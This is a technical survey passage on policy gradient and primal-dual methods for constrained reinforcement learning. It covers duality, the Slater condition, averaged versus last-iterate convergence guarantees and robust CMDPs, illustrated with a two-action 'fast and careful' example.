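# Policy gradient methods for constrained reinforcement learning and their convergence guarantees

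## The constrained problem and the kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards that follow its actions. In constrained reinforcement learning, the program also receives a second signal, and it must maximise its expected total reward while keeping the expected total of the second signal above a set level. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network controller that maximises throughput while keeping average connectivity above a target rate. Policy gradient methods treat the rule for acting as a function with adjustable parameters and change those parameters in small steps, each in a direction that raises the expected totals. A convergence guarantee is a theorem about how close the steps come to the best rule that meets the constraint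 and how many steps that takes.

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book. Routledge describes the book's subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Gradient methods followed soon after. In *Self Learning Control of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Vázquez Abad and Krishnamurthy (2003) trained randomised policies from simulation. In *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, Borkar (2005) analysed a scheme in which one component learns the policy while another learns to estimate how good it is. In *An actor–critic algorithm with function approximation*, Bhatnagar (2010) applied the actor-critic approach to problems with too many states to list in a table.

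### States, values and the constraint

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a transition rule $P(s'\mid s,a)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The first state comes from a starting distribution $\rho$. A policy $\pi$ gives each action a probability in each state, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Rewards $r(s,a)$ lie between 0 and 1. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. The value of a policy is its expected discounted total:

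$$V_r^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^2\,r(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\,\big]\quad\text{with } s_0=s,$$

and $V_r^\pi(\rho)$ is the average of this over starting states. The weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma=0.99$ a value can be anything from 0 to 100. $Q_r^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the first action is $a$ and the policy takes over afterwards. The advantage $A_r^\pi(s,a)=Q_r^\pi(s,a)-V_r^\pi(s)$ then measures how much better $a$ is than what the policy does on average in that state.

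A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a utility $g(s,a)$, also between 0 and 1, and a threshold $b$. The utility has its own value $V_g^\pi$ and advantage $A_g^\pi$, built in the same way, and the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_g^{\pi}(\rho)\ge b.$$

*Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses this formulation. Much of the safety literature, including *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a cost $c$ whose expected total must stay below a limit $d$. For costs between 0 and 1, the two forms are equivalent under $g=1-c$ and $b=1/(1-\gamma)-d$. With several constraints, each has its own utility and threshold.

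### Fast and careful

A problem small enough to solve by hand already has most of the difficulties. It has one state and two actions. "Fast" earns reward 1 and utility 0, "careful" earns reward 0 and utility 1, and the required utility is 0.4. Set $\gamma=0$, so that a policy's value is just its expected payoff on a single decision. (With only one state, a larger $\gamma$ multiplies every value by $1/(1-\gamma)$. If the threshold scales with it, nothing else changes.)

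Let $p$ be the probability of playing fast. The expected reward is $p$ and the expected utility is $1-p$, so the constraint requires $p\le 0.6$. The best policy sets $p=0.6$ and has an expected reward of 0.6. Of the two deterministic policies, always playing fast violates the constraint, and always playing careful satisfies it by a margin of 0.6 but has a reward of 0, the lowest possible.

Ordinary MDPs don't behave like this: without a constraint, some deterministic policy is always among the best. Kushwaha and colleagues connect randomised optimal policies with having multiple constraints, but the example has a single constraint, and one is enough. The amount of randomness needed is small, though. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, a journal article of 1996, contains a proof that with $M$ constraints some optimal policy uses at most $M$ more actions than a deterministic one.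 With a million states and one constraint, then, some best policy is deterministic everywhere except possibly in one state, where it mixes two actions. Finding that state and the exact mixing probability is the hard part. (All this concerns stationary policies, which look only at the current state. For $\gamma\ge 1/2$, a controller with a clock could reach the same discounted totals by a fixed schedule of fast and careful steps.)

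### The multiplier as a price

The usual way to handle the constraint is to fold it into the objective. The Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^{\pi}(\rho)+\lambda\,\big(V_g^{\pi}(\rho)-b\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

which the policy should make large and the multiplier $\lambda$ should make small. For a fixed $\lambda$ the constraint has gone, and what remains is an ordinary MDP with reward $r+\lambda g$. Kushwaha and colleagues read the multiplier as a price, and in utility form it is the amount of reward that one unit of utility is worth.

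In the example, $L=p+\lambda(0.6-p)$. The best response is always to play fast when $\lambda=0.5$ and always to play careful when $\lambda=2$. The two actions give the same value of $L$ only when $\lambda=1$, and that value is 0.6, the best constrained reward. The multiplier also measures how the best reward changes with the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 0.4 to 0.3 raises the best reward from 0.6 to 0.7, which is one unit of reward per unit of utility given up. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that raising the threshold by a small amount $\delta$ reduces the best reward by at least $\lambda^\star\delta$, where $\lambda^\star$ is the best multiplier. Strong duality guarantees that the maximum of $L$ equals the best constrained reward for some multiplier, provided that some policy's utility strictly exceeds the threshold.

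At $\lambda=1$, the Lagrangian does not depend on $p$, so $p=0$, $p=0.6$ and $p=1$ all score 0.6, although $p=1$ violates the constraint and $p=0$ earns no reward. Knowing the optimal multiplier therefore does not determine which policy to use.

### Parametrised policies and their gradients

A small CMDP with known transition probabilities can be solved as a linear programme, without gradients. Let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The expected reward, the expected utility and the equations that balance the flow into and out of each state are all linear in $x$. Dividing the optimal $x(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in $s$ gives the action probabilities.

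The programme can become too large to solve because it has one unknown for every state-action pair. A machine with a hundred on/off sensors, for example, has $2^{100}$ states, about $10^{30}$. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore recommend the method only for problems of moderate size. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* that theoretical bounds which grow with the number of states also become useless in continuous or very large state spaces.

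Practitioners restrict attention to policies $\pi_\theta$ with a parameter vector $\theta$ of manageable length. The softmax policy keeps one score per state-action pair and makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. It can represent any stochastic policy (deterministic ones only in the limit), but it needs as many parameters as there are pairs. A log-linear policy computes the score as $\theta^\top\phi(s,a)$ from a feature vector $\phi(s,a)$, so that states with similar features share parameters, and a neural network replaces the linear score with a learned one. Ding and colleagues give further reasons for searching over policies directly, including that the method works on the quantities of interest, $V_r$ and $V_g$, and that simulated runs of the policy suffice to estimate the gradients. However, a short parameter vector may be unable to express the best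 policy, or even any policy that meets the constraint.

The policy gradient is the derivative of the expected total with respect to $\theta$. For the Lagrangian it is

$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d,\;a\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(A_r(s,a)+\lambda A_g(s,a)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\Big],$$

where $d(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits $s$. Each term raises the log-probability of actions that do better than the policy's average at the current price and lowers it for actions that do worse.

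Plain gradients measure a step by the change in the parameters, and this can be a poor proxy for the change in behaviour. The natural policy gradient (NPG), which Ding and colleagues trace to Kakade (2002), corrects for it with the Fisher information matrix $F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi_\theta\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta^\top]$, with states and actions drawn as before:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,F(\theta)^{\dagger}\,\nabla_\theta L.$$

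Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, which stands in for the ordinary inverse because $F$ is often singular. (Adding the same constant to every softmax score, for instance, changes nothing about the policy.)

In the example with fast and careful actions, let the probability of fast be $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, with a single parameter $\theta$. The plain gradient is $p(1-p)(1-\lambda)$, the Fisher matrix is the number $p(1-p)$, and the natural gradient is their ratio, $1-\lambda$. Suppose training has reached $p=0.99$, which is far from safe, and the multiplier $\lambda$ has risen to 2. With $\eta=0.5$, a plain step moves $p$ from 0.99 to 0.98995, while a natural step moves it to 0.9836, more than a hundred times as far. The plain gradient is tiny because a nearly deterministic policy barely changes with $\theta$. NPG can also overshoot. From $p=0.5$ with $\lambda=0$,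 one natural step with $\eta=0.5$ gives $p=0.622$ and a utility of 0.378, just under the threshold.

### What a convergence theorem bounds

Early results in the area were weak in two ways. The algorithms of Vázquez Abad and Krishnamurthy converge to Kuhn-Tucker points, where the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum hold but a much better policy may exist elsewhere. And many of the early guarantees were asymptotic: they described the limit of infinitely many updates and gave no rate. Ding and colleagues proved global convergence at a stated rate for NPG-PD, a method that takes an NPG step on the policy and a gradient step on the multiplier in the same loop. Their tolerance $\epsilon$ applies to these two quantities after $T$ updates:

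$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(V_r^{\star}-V_r^{(t)}\big)\le\epsilon,\qquad \Big[\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(b-V_g^{(t)}\big)\Big]_+\le\epsilon,$$

where $V_r^\star$ is the best constrained value, $V^{(t)}$ belongs to the policy at update $t$, and $[x]_+$ means $\max(x,0)$. Both are averages over the whole of training, and they can be small without any single policy in the sum being acceptable.

One way to use such a theorem is with a mixture policy, which means storing every policy from training, drawing one at random, and following it. Lu and colleagues object to the memory this takes and, more seriously, to the constraint holding only on average over the draw. Suppose 60 of 100 stored policies always play fast and 40 always play careful. The mixture has utility 0.4 and reward 0.6, which is formally optimal. But if a manufacturer draws once per machine, about 60 of every 100 machines it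 ships will never play careful. Redrawing before every decision removes the problem in this one-state example. With many states, a single policy equivalent to the mixture also exists, but computing it requires knowing how often each stored policy visits each state, which is infeasible in a large problem.

A last-iterate guarantee avoids these problems by bounding the optimality gap and the shortfall of the final policy. Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, argue that safety-critical uses need this kind of guarantee because a single policy is deployed. An averaged guarantee does not imply a last-iterate one. When Lu and colleagues run NPG-PD on a constrained problem with one state and two actions, its successive policies oscillate.

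Averaging has a second consequence, for whoever has to live through the training. Suppose a learner alternates between two policies, one 0.3 above the required utility and one 0.3 below it:

| Round | Probability of fast | Reward | Utility | Shortfall (0.4 − utility) | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Even | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 |

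The average violation is zero, and so is the average optimality gap, because the mean reward is the optimal 0.6. Yet every second round is unsafe, and the averages look perfect only because the unsafe rounds earn exactly the extra reward that the safe ones give up. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations" in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020). In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues trace the cancellations to the oscillation of the underlying method, so a sharper proof would not remove them.

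The stricter measure adds up only the shortfalls. Over $K$ rounds with policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$, Zhou and colleagues distinguish

$$\text{soft}=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(b-V_g^{\pi_k}\big)\Big]_+\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{hard}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[b-V_g^{\pi_k}\big]_+.$$

For the alternating learner, the soft violation after 1,000 rounds is 0 and the hard violation is 150. A bound on the hard violation also bounds the soft violation, but the converse does not hold. A bound on the hard violation also limits how many rounds can fall short by a given amount. If the hard violation is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds, then at most 1,000 of those rounds can have fallen short by 0.1 or more. Such a bound still allows violations, as long as they become rare or small.

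Hard-violation bounds and last-iterate guarantees are separate improvements. An algorithm can end with an excellent policy after violating the constraints heavily during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. It can also keep its hard violation low over a million rounds and still stop on a round with a bad policy. When the learner explores, violation during training must be defined more carefully, because the policy it executes to collect data can differ from the one it returns. Zhou and colleagues make this distinction, and their violation bound is weaker for the executed policy.

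Guarantees also differ in the unit they count. Ding and colleagues state two rates for the same method, $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ updates with exact gradients and $O(1/\epsilon^4)$ simulated trajectories when the gradients are estimates. At $\epsilon=0.01$, leaving out constants, these come to ten thousand updates and a hundred million trajectories. Exact gradients require exact values, which in practice means a known model of the environment. Estimation takes many samples even in the two-action example. At $p=0.6$, the average utility over 100 plays has a standard error of about 0.05, so a policy exactly at the threshold looks unsafe in nearly half of such trials, and cutting the error to 0.01 takes 2,400 plays. Trajectories and environment steps are also different units. Zhou and colleagues count rounds in which a sampling routine supplies states, and at $\gamma=0.99$ a straightforward implementation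 of one round takes on the order of a hundred environment steps.

Rates stated in terms of the same $\epsilon$ are therefore easy to misread. The $O(1/\epsilon^2)$ bound of Ding and colleagues is for an average over training. For problems small enough to list their states, Lu and colleagues prove a last-iterate bound, which is for a policy that someone can deploy. Their method has no inner loop and needs $\tilde O(1/\epsilon^{3.5})$ policy gradient evaluations, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. At $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is roughly 3,000 evaluations, compared with 100 for the older bound, but the higher count does not make the newer result a step back because the guarantees differ.

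### Expected totals and single trajectories

Even an optimal solution to a CMDP guarantees the constraint only in expectation. In the example, the best policy plays fast on 60% of decisions and earns zero utility on each of them. Its expected utility over ten decisions is 4, as required, but the number of careful moves varies between runs and is 3 or fewer in 38% of them.

*Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) describes constraints that require the total to meet the threshold in expectation, with certainty, or with at least a given probability, and constraints that limit its variance. Piunovskiy notes that the certain version often has no solution. Where it has one, the controller generally needs memory, because its choices depend on how much of the allowance it has already used, and Piunovskiy adds that running total to the state. For example,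 over ten decisions between fast and careful, a controller that keeps count can play careful exactly four times and fast exactly six. This gives a utility of 4 and a reward of 6 on every run, while the random policy earns that reward only on average. With a single decision, keeping count cannot help, and the certain version forces $p=0$.

The distinction between constraining the expectation and constraining each sample path mostly disappears when the objective is a long-run average and every policy keeps returning to the same set of states. Vázquez Abad and Krishnamurthy observe that the two constraints are then equivalent, since random variation averages out over a single long run. Discounted totals lack this property because the early steps dominate them. With $\gamma=0.9$, everything from the fiftieth step onward carries about half a percent of the weight, so a policy that is safe at first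 and dangerous later can still satisfy the constraint. Averaging over starting states can also hide poor performance. For example, a policy with utility 0.8 from half of the starting states and 0 from the other half meets a threshold of 0.4.

Some requirements must hold at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the examples of a robot arm's torque limit, where a single violation can damage the hardware, and the minimum distance that a self-driving car must keep. Engineers often enforce these requirements outside the learned policy, with a filter that overrides unsafe actions. The survey also describes encoding them in a CMDP by having any violation send the process, at a heavy penalty, to a failure state that it never leaves. If the constraint assigns a cost of 1 to entering that state, the expected total cost is the probability of failure (ignoring discounting), so a limit of 0.01 permits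 failure in one run out of a hundred.

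## Checking that a Lagrange multiplier can solve the problem

A Lagrange multiplier can solve the problem only if, for some value of the multiplier, the maximum of the Lagrangian equals the best reward achievable under the constraint. Optimisation theory guarantees this equality, under mild conditions, when the objective is concave and the feasible set is convex. However, Ding and colleagues prove that there is a CMDP whose reward value is not concave in the policy parameters and whose set of feasible parameters is not convex.

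For example, suppose a robot turns left or right into one of two corridors, then either brakes or rushes, and the constraint requires it to brake with probability at least 0.8. One policy always turns left, and would brake in the left corridor and rush in the right one. The mirror-image policy always turns right, and would brake in the right corridor and rush in the left one. Both satisfy the constraint because they always brake in the corridor they enter. Averaging their probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time and brakes half the time in either corridor. This policy brakes with probability 0.5, which violates the constraint, so the feasible set is not convex. For the same reason, a reward for braking would not be concave. Averaging softmax scores instead of probabilities leads to the same problem, because scores of 5 and −5 average to 0, which again makes every probability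 one half.

### The occupancy measure

The average went wrong because it gave weight to instructions for corridors that the robot never enters. Averaging what the two policies actually do avoids this. The occupancy measure $x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s,a_t=a)$ describes what a policy does, and its entries are the unknowns in the linear programme for small CMDPs. In full, that programme is

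$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,g(s,a)\ge b,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s.$$

The second line contains the flow equations. If two occupancy measures satisfy them, their average does too, and its reward and utility are the averages of the two measures' rewards and utilities. For the robot, the average puts equal weight on braking in the left corridor and braking in the right one. The corresponding policy turns left half the time and always brakes.

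*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) works with this linear programme directly and also attaches multipliers to the flow equations. The resulting Lagrangian is linear in $x$ and linear in the multipliers, but it needs one extra multiplier per state.

### Strong duality

Strong duality follows from the linear form. Let $v(\tau)$ be the best reward when the threshold is $b+\tau$. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two thresholds gives the occupancy measure of another policy. Its reward is the average of the two best rewards, and its utility is at least the average of the two thresholds, so $v$ is concave. Therefore $v$ has a supporting line at $\tau=0$, whose slope we write as $-\lambda^\star$. Then $v(\tau)\le v(0)-\lambda^\star\tau$ for every $\tau$, and $\lambda^\star\ge 0$ because a higher threshold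 never increases the best reward.

Now take any policy $\pi$ and set $\tau=V_g^\pi(\rho)-b$. Its reward is at most $v(\tau)$, hence

$$V_r^\pi(\rho)+\lambda^\star\big(V_g^\pi(\rho)-b\big)\le v(0)=V_r^\star.$$

At the price $\lambda^\star$, then, no policy has a Lagrangian value above $V_r^\star$. The best constrained policy has a value of at least $V_r^\star$ at any non-negative price, because it has no shortfall. Putting the two together,

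$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)=V_r^\star.$$

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved this for both continuous and discrete problems, assuming bounded rewards and a policy that satisfies the constraints by some margin. Ding and colleagues also cite Altman's 1999 book for this result. The inner maximum, as a function of $\lambda$, is the dual function, which is always convex and has one variable per constraint, however many states there are. But evaluating it at a single $\lambda$ requires solving an ordinary MDP to optimality. Paternain and colleagues assume a solver that comes close to this, and Ding and colleagues later proved global convergence without one.

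### The Slater condition and the size of the multiplier

The Slater condition requires that some policy $\bar\pi$ satisfy the constraint with a margin $\xi>0$, that is, $V_g^{\bar\pi}(\rho)-b\ge\xi$. This keeps the supporting line in the proof from being vertical, so the multiplier is finite.

We can check the condition by maximising the utility alone, which is an ordinary MDP problem. In the example with fast and careful actions, the policy with the highest utility always plays careful, and its margin is $\xi=0.6$. If the highest utility is below $b$, no policy satisfies the constraint, and the dual function decreases without bound as $\lambda$ grows. If the highest utility equals $b$, a finite CMDP still has no duality gap, by linear programming duality, but the optimal multipliers have no upper bound. For instance, with a threshold of 1, only the policy that always plays careful is feasible,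 and every $\lambda\ge1$ is optimal.

When policy gradients do the maximising, finding a policy whose estimated utility exceeds the threshold by more than the estimation error shows that the constraint is strictly feasible. Failing to find one is inconclusive, because the search may have stalled or the policy class may be too small. With several constraints, a single policy must exceed all the thresholds. Suppose one utility is 1 for fast, another is 1 for careful, and both thresholds are 0.6. Each threshold is attainable alone, but no policy attains both. The right test is to maximise the smallest margin by which a policy's utilities exceed their thresholds, which is again a linear programme in $x$.

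The Slater policy also limits how large the multiplier can be. By strong duality, its Lagrangian value at $\lambda^\star$ cannot exceed $V_r^\star$:

$$V_r^\star\ \ge\ V_r^{\bar\pi}(\rho)+\lambda^\star\big(V_g^{\bar\pi}(\rho)-b\big)\ \ge\ V_r^{\bar\pi}(\rho)+\lambda^\star\xi,$$

and therefore

$$\lambda^\star\le\frac{V_r^\star-V_r^{\bar\pi}(\rho)}{\xi}.$$

For always-careful this gives $\lambda^\star\le(0.6-0)/0.6=1$, which is exact. Before training, $V_r^\star$ is unknown, so Ding and colleagues replace the numerator with the largest possible difference between two values, $1/(1-\gamma)$. They then double the result and, after every update, project the multiplier onto the interval

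$$\Big[0,\ \frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi}\Big],$$

meaning that they move it to the nearest endpoint if it has left the interval.

The doubling makes it possible to bound the violation. A convergence proof typically bounds a sum of the form $V_r^\star-V_r^\pi+C\,[b-V_g^\pi]_+$. A policy that violates the constraint can earn more than $V_r^\star$, so $V_r^\star-V_r^\pi$ can be negative and cancel the violation term. In the example, $C=1$ makes the sum zero for every $p$ above 0.6, even when the policy always plays fast. With $C=2$, the sum is $p-0.6$, which equals the violation. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that if $C\ge2\lambda^\star$ and the sum is at most $\delta$, the violation is at most $2\delta/C$.

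In the example, the interval is $[0,3.33]$. The margin $\xi$ is a difference between discounted totals, so its size depends on the horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$, a margin of 0.6 on every step makes $\xi=60$ and gives the same interval, whereas a margin of 0.6 in total gives an upper end of 333. If the interval is too short, the policy violates the constraint permanently. In the example, capping the multiplier at 0.8 leaves playing fast as the best response at every allowed value. When the multiplier stays at its upper end and the policy still violates the constraint, the cap may be too low or the constraint may be impossible to meet. Maximising the utility alone distinguishes the two cases, because it shows whether any policy can meet the constraint.

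### Why a fixed weight is not enough

Running an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on the weighted reward $r+\lambda^\star g$ may not solve the constrained problem, even when $\lambda^\star$ is known. In the example with fast and careful actions, all policies tie at $\lambda^\star=1$, so the algorithm may return one that violates the constraint. Changing the weight slightly doesn't help, because the optimal policy always chooses the fast action at 0.99 and always chooses the careful action at 1.01.

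Ties of this kind are common in finite CMDPs. If we plot each policy as a point, with its utility on one axis and its reward on the other, the points fill a convex polygon because the problem is linear in $x$. Every corner belongs to some deterministic policy. The threshold rarely coincides with a corner, so when the constraint binds, the best constrained policy usually lies partway along an edge. At the multiplier $\lambda^\star$, all policies on that edge tie for the highest Lagrangian value, and the policy at one end violates the constraint.

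*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that non-convexity does not explain the limits of weighted rewards, because the duality gap is zero. Paternain and colleagues describe the constrained and weighted problems as tracing the same front of trade-offs between objectives. This is right for the values, but an algorithm that returns deterministic policies reaches only the corners of the front. An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for acting randomly, removes ties between equally good policies but slightly changes the problem.

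### Policy classes that leave policies out

The proof of strong duality uses the policy defined by an averaged occupancy measure. The result carries over to the tabular softmax class, but a smaller class may not contain that policy. If the only permitted policies in the two-action example are the two deterministic ones, the best feasible policy always takes the careful action and has a reward of 0. The dual function is still the larger of $0.6\lambda$ and $1-0.4\lambda$, and its minimum is still 0.6. The duality gap is therefore 0.6, which equals the reward of the best feasible randomised policy.

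Paternain and colleagues bound the loss for classes that come close to every policy. Suppose that for any policy the class contains one whose action probabilities differ from it, summed over actions, by at most $\nu$ in each state. Let $D_\theta$ be the minimum of the dual function when the policy must come from the class. For rewards and utilities between 0 and 1,

$$V_r^\star-\frac{(1+\lambda_\nu)\,\nu}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \le\ D_\theta\ \le\ V_r^\star,$$

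where $\lambda_\nu$ is the optimal multiplier after raising the threshold by $\nu/(1-\gamma)^2$. (The printed theorem has $1-\gamma$ without the square. That version fits values multiplied by $1-\gamma$, because one step of the proof leaves out the factor that converts frequencies to totals.)

Replacing a policy with its nearest neighbour in the class changes each value by at most $\nu/(1-\gamma)^2$. The threshold is tightened so that the best policy for the tightened problem can be replaced in this way and still meet the original threshold. The replacement loses at most $\nu/(1-\gamma)^2$ of reward, and the tightening lowers the optimal reward by at most $\lambda_\nu$ per unit. The reward of the best feasible policy in the class therefore falls short of $V_r^\star$ by at most the sum of these two losses, which also bounds the duality gap.

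For long horizons, the bound is useful only if $\nu$ is very small. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda_\nu=1$, it allows a loss of up to $20{,}000\,\nu$. No value exceeds 100, so the bound is informative only for $\nu$ below 0.005, and guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 requires $\nu$ to be at most 0.00005. Paternain and colleagues also caution that the networks used in practice often output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. A bell curve over speeds, for example, cannot put 60% of its weight near fast, 40% near slow and almost none between them.

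In their experiment, an agent crosses a grid by one of two bridges. The shorter bridge is unsafe, and the agent must avoid it with 99% probability. With a table of softmax scores and an exact solver for each multiplier, the gap effectively vanished. When each group of neighbouring cells had to share one set of action probabilities, the gap grew with group size, and with very large groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

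### When the transition model is uncertain

Engineers often train a policy in a simulator whose transition probabilities are only approximately right. A robust CMDP replaces the single transition rule with a set $\mathcal P$ of possible rules and judges each policy by its worst case:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_r^{\pi,P}(\rho)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_{P\in\mathcal P}V_g^{\pi,P}(\rho)\ge b.$$

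The worst transition rule for reward can differ from the worst one for utility, and both can change with the policy. The worst-case occupancy measures then no longer form a convex set, as *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (Ganguly, Ghosh et al., 2025) explains. The averaging step therefore fails, even when the Slater condition holds.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, construct a counterexample with two states: home, which gives reward 1, and away, which gives utility 1. The agent starts at home, where it can either stay or try to leave. Trying to leave fails with probability $p$, which lies between 0.25 and 0.75. From away, the agent always returns home. Total reward is lowest when leaving is easiest ($p=0.25$),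 and total utility is lowest when leaving is hardest ($p=0.75$), so a policy's worst-case reward and worst-case utility come from different models.

Set $\gamma=0.5$ and $b=0.1$. The best feasible policy tries to leave 42% of the time and has a worst-case reward of 1.727, but the dual value is 1.755. At the optimal multiplier, about 2.45, never leaving and always trying to leave tie at 1.755. The policy that solves the problem has a Lagrangian value of only 1.727, so it is not even among the maximisers, and breaking ties more cleverly would not find it. (The illustration in the paper uses a threshold of 1, which no policy can meet, since the highest worst-case utility is 2/9. The paper's formulas do give a gap at 0.1.)

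One remedy is to enlarge the set of policies. Suppose the agent chooses at random, once before starting, between never leaving (55%) and always trying (45%). If each policy is judged by its own worst case, the average utility is 0.1 and the average reward is 1.755, which closes the gap. Ganguly and colleagues mention an earlier primal-dual method that recovers strong duality with an ensemble of learned policies, but it has no bound on the number of iterations. Ma and colleagues add that a positive gap does not by itself rule out convergence of a primal-dual method.

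Policy gradient steps on the robust Lagrangian can also become trapped at a local optimum. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) proves this for a case with only two possible models. Strong duality would not help there, because finding the best policy is hard even with the multiplier fixed. The paper instead uses the epigraph form, which turns the objective into another constraint. The method checks whether any policy reaches a given reward target while meeting the threshold, and finds the best target by binary search.

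The 2025 methods drop both the multiplier and the search. Ma and colleagues' algorithm keeps a running reward target. If the policy falls short of the utility threshold, the algorithm takes a natural gradient step to raise utility. If the policy falls short of the reward target, the step raises reward. If the policy meets both within a tolerance, the algorithm stores it and resets the target to the policy's reward. In a grid world whose floor turns slippery after training, this method learned the longer, safe path, while the non-robust algorithm it builds on converged to the short, risky one.

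Ganguly and colleagues instead minimise the larger of two worst-case quantities. In utility form, the objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \max\Big\{\frac1M\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-V_r^\pi\Big),\ b+\xi-V_g^\pi\Big\},\qquad M=\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)\,\xi}.$$

The large constant $M$ shrinks the reward term, so the method first improves the utility of a policy that falls well short of the tightened threshold. In tests on four environments, the method ran about two to six times as fast as the epigraph method. However, its strongest guarantee requires the optimal policy itself to satisfy the constraint with a known margin $\xi$, while the Slater condition requires this only of some policy. The stronger assumption fails whenever the constraint binds, as it does in the example with fast and careful actions.

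*Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (Satheesh, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) extends this objective to long-run averages. The table gives the order of each rate for a target accuracy $\epsilon$, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Constraint violation | Iterations | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epigraph form with binary search | up to $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ per target | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
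| Ma and colleagues | up to $\epsilon$, plus a term linear in the diameter of $\mathcal P$ | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Ganguly and colleagues, optimal policy has known margin $\xi$ | none | $\xi^{-2}\epsilon^{-2}$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
| Ganguly and colleagues, no margin | up to $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |
| Satheesh and colleagues, with margin | up to $\epsilon$ | – | $\epsilon^{-4}$ |
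| Satheesh and colleagues, no margin | up to $\epsilon$ | – | $\epsilon^{-6}$ |

The extra term in the result of Ma and colleagues also applies to the optimality gap, and more training does not remove it. They added it after a discussion with reviewers exposed an error in the first version of the proof. The sample counts for the epigraph method and for Ganguly and colleagues come from a comparison by Satheesh and colleagues. That comparison also lists $\epsilon^{-6}$ for Ma and colleagues, although they derive $\epsilon^{-4}$ for one common type of uncertainty set. The iteration counts for the discounted methods also assume access to a routine that computes the worst-case value of any policy. Such routines are efficient when the uncertainty in each state-action pair is independent of the others, but Ganguly and colleagues warn that without such structure the evaluation alone is NP-hard.

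## Updating the policy and the multiplier together

At each iteration, primal-dual methods take one gradient step on the policy at the current multiplier and one step on the multiplier at the current policy, so they don't have to solve a full MDP for every multiplier they try. Ding and colleagues trace the idea of updating both at once to work by Arrow in 1958. The theorems below assume exact values and gradients.

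### The plain update

The simplest version is policy gradient primal-dual (PG-PD), which Ding and colleagues attribute to Vázquez Abad and Krishnamurthy:

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\mathcal P_\Theta\Big(\theta^{(t)}+\eta_1\nabla_\theta L\big(\theta^{(t)},\lambda^{(t)}\big)\Big),\qquad \lambda^{(t+1)}=\mathcal P_\Lambda\Big(\lambda^{(t)}-\eta_2\big(V_g^{(t)}(\rho)-b\big)\Big).$$

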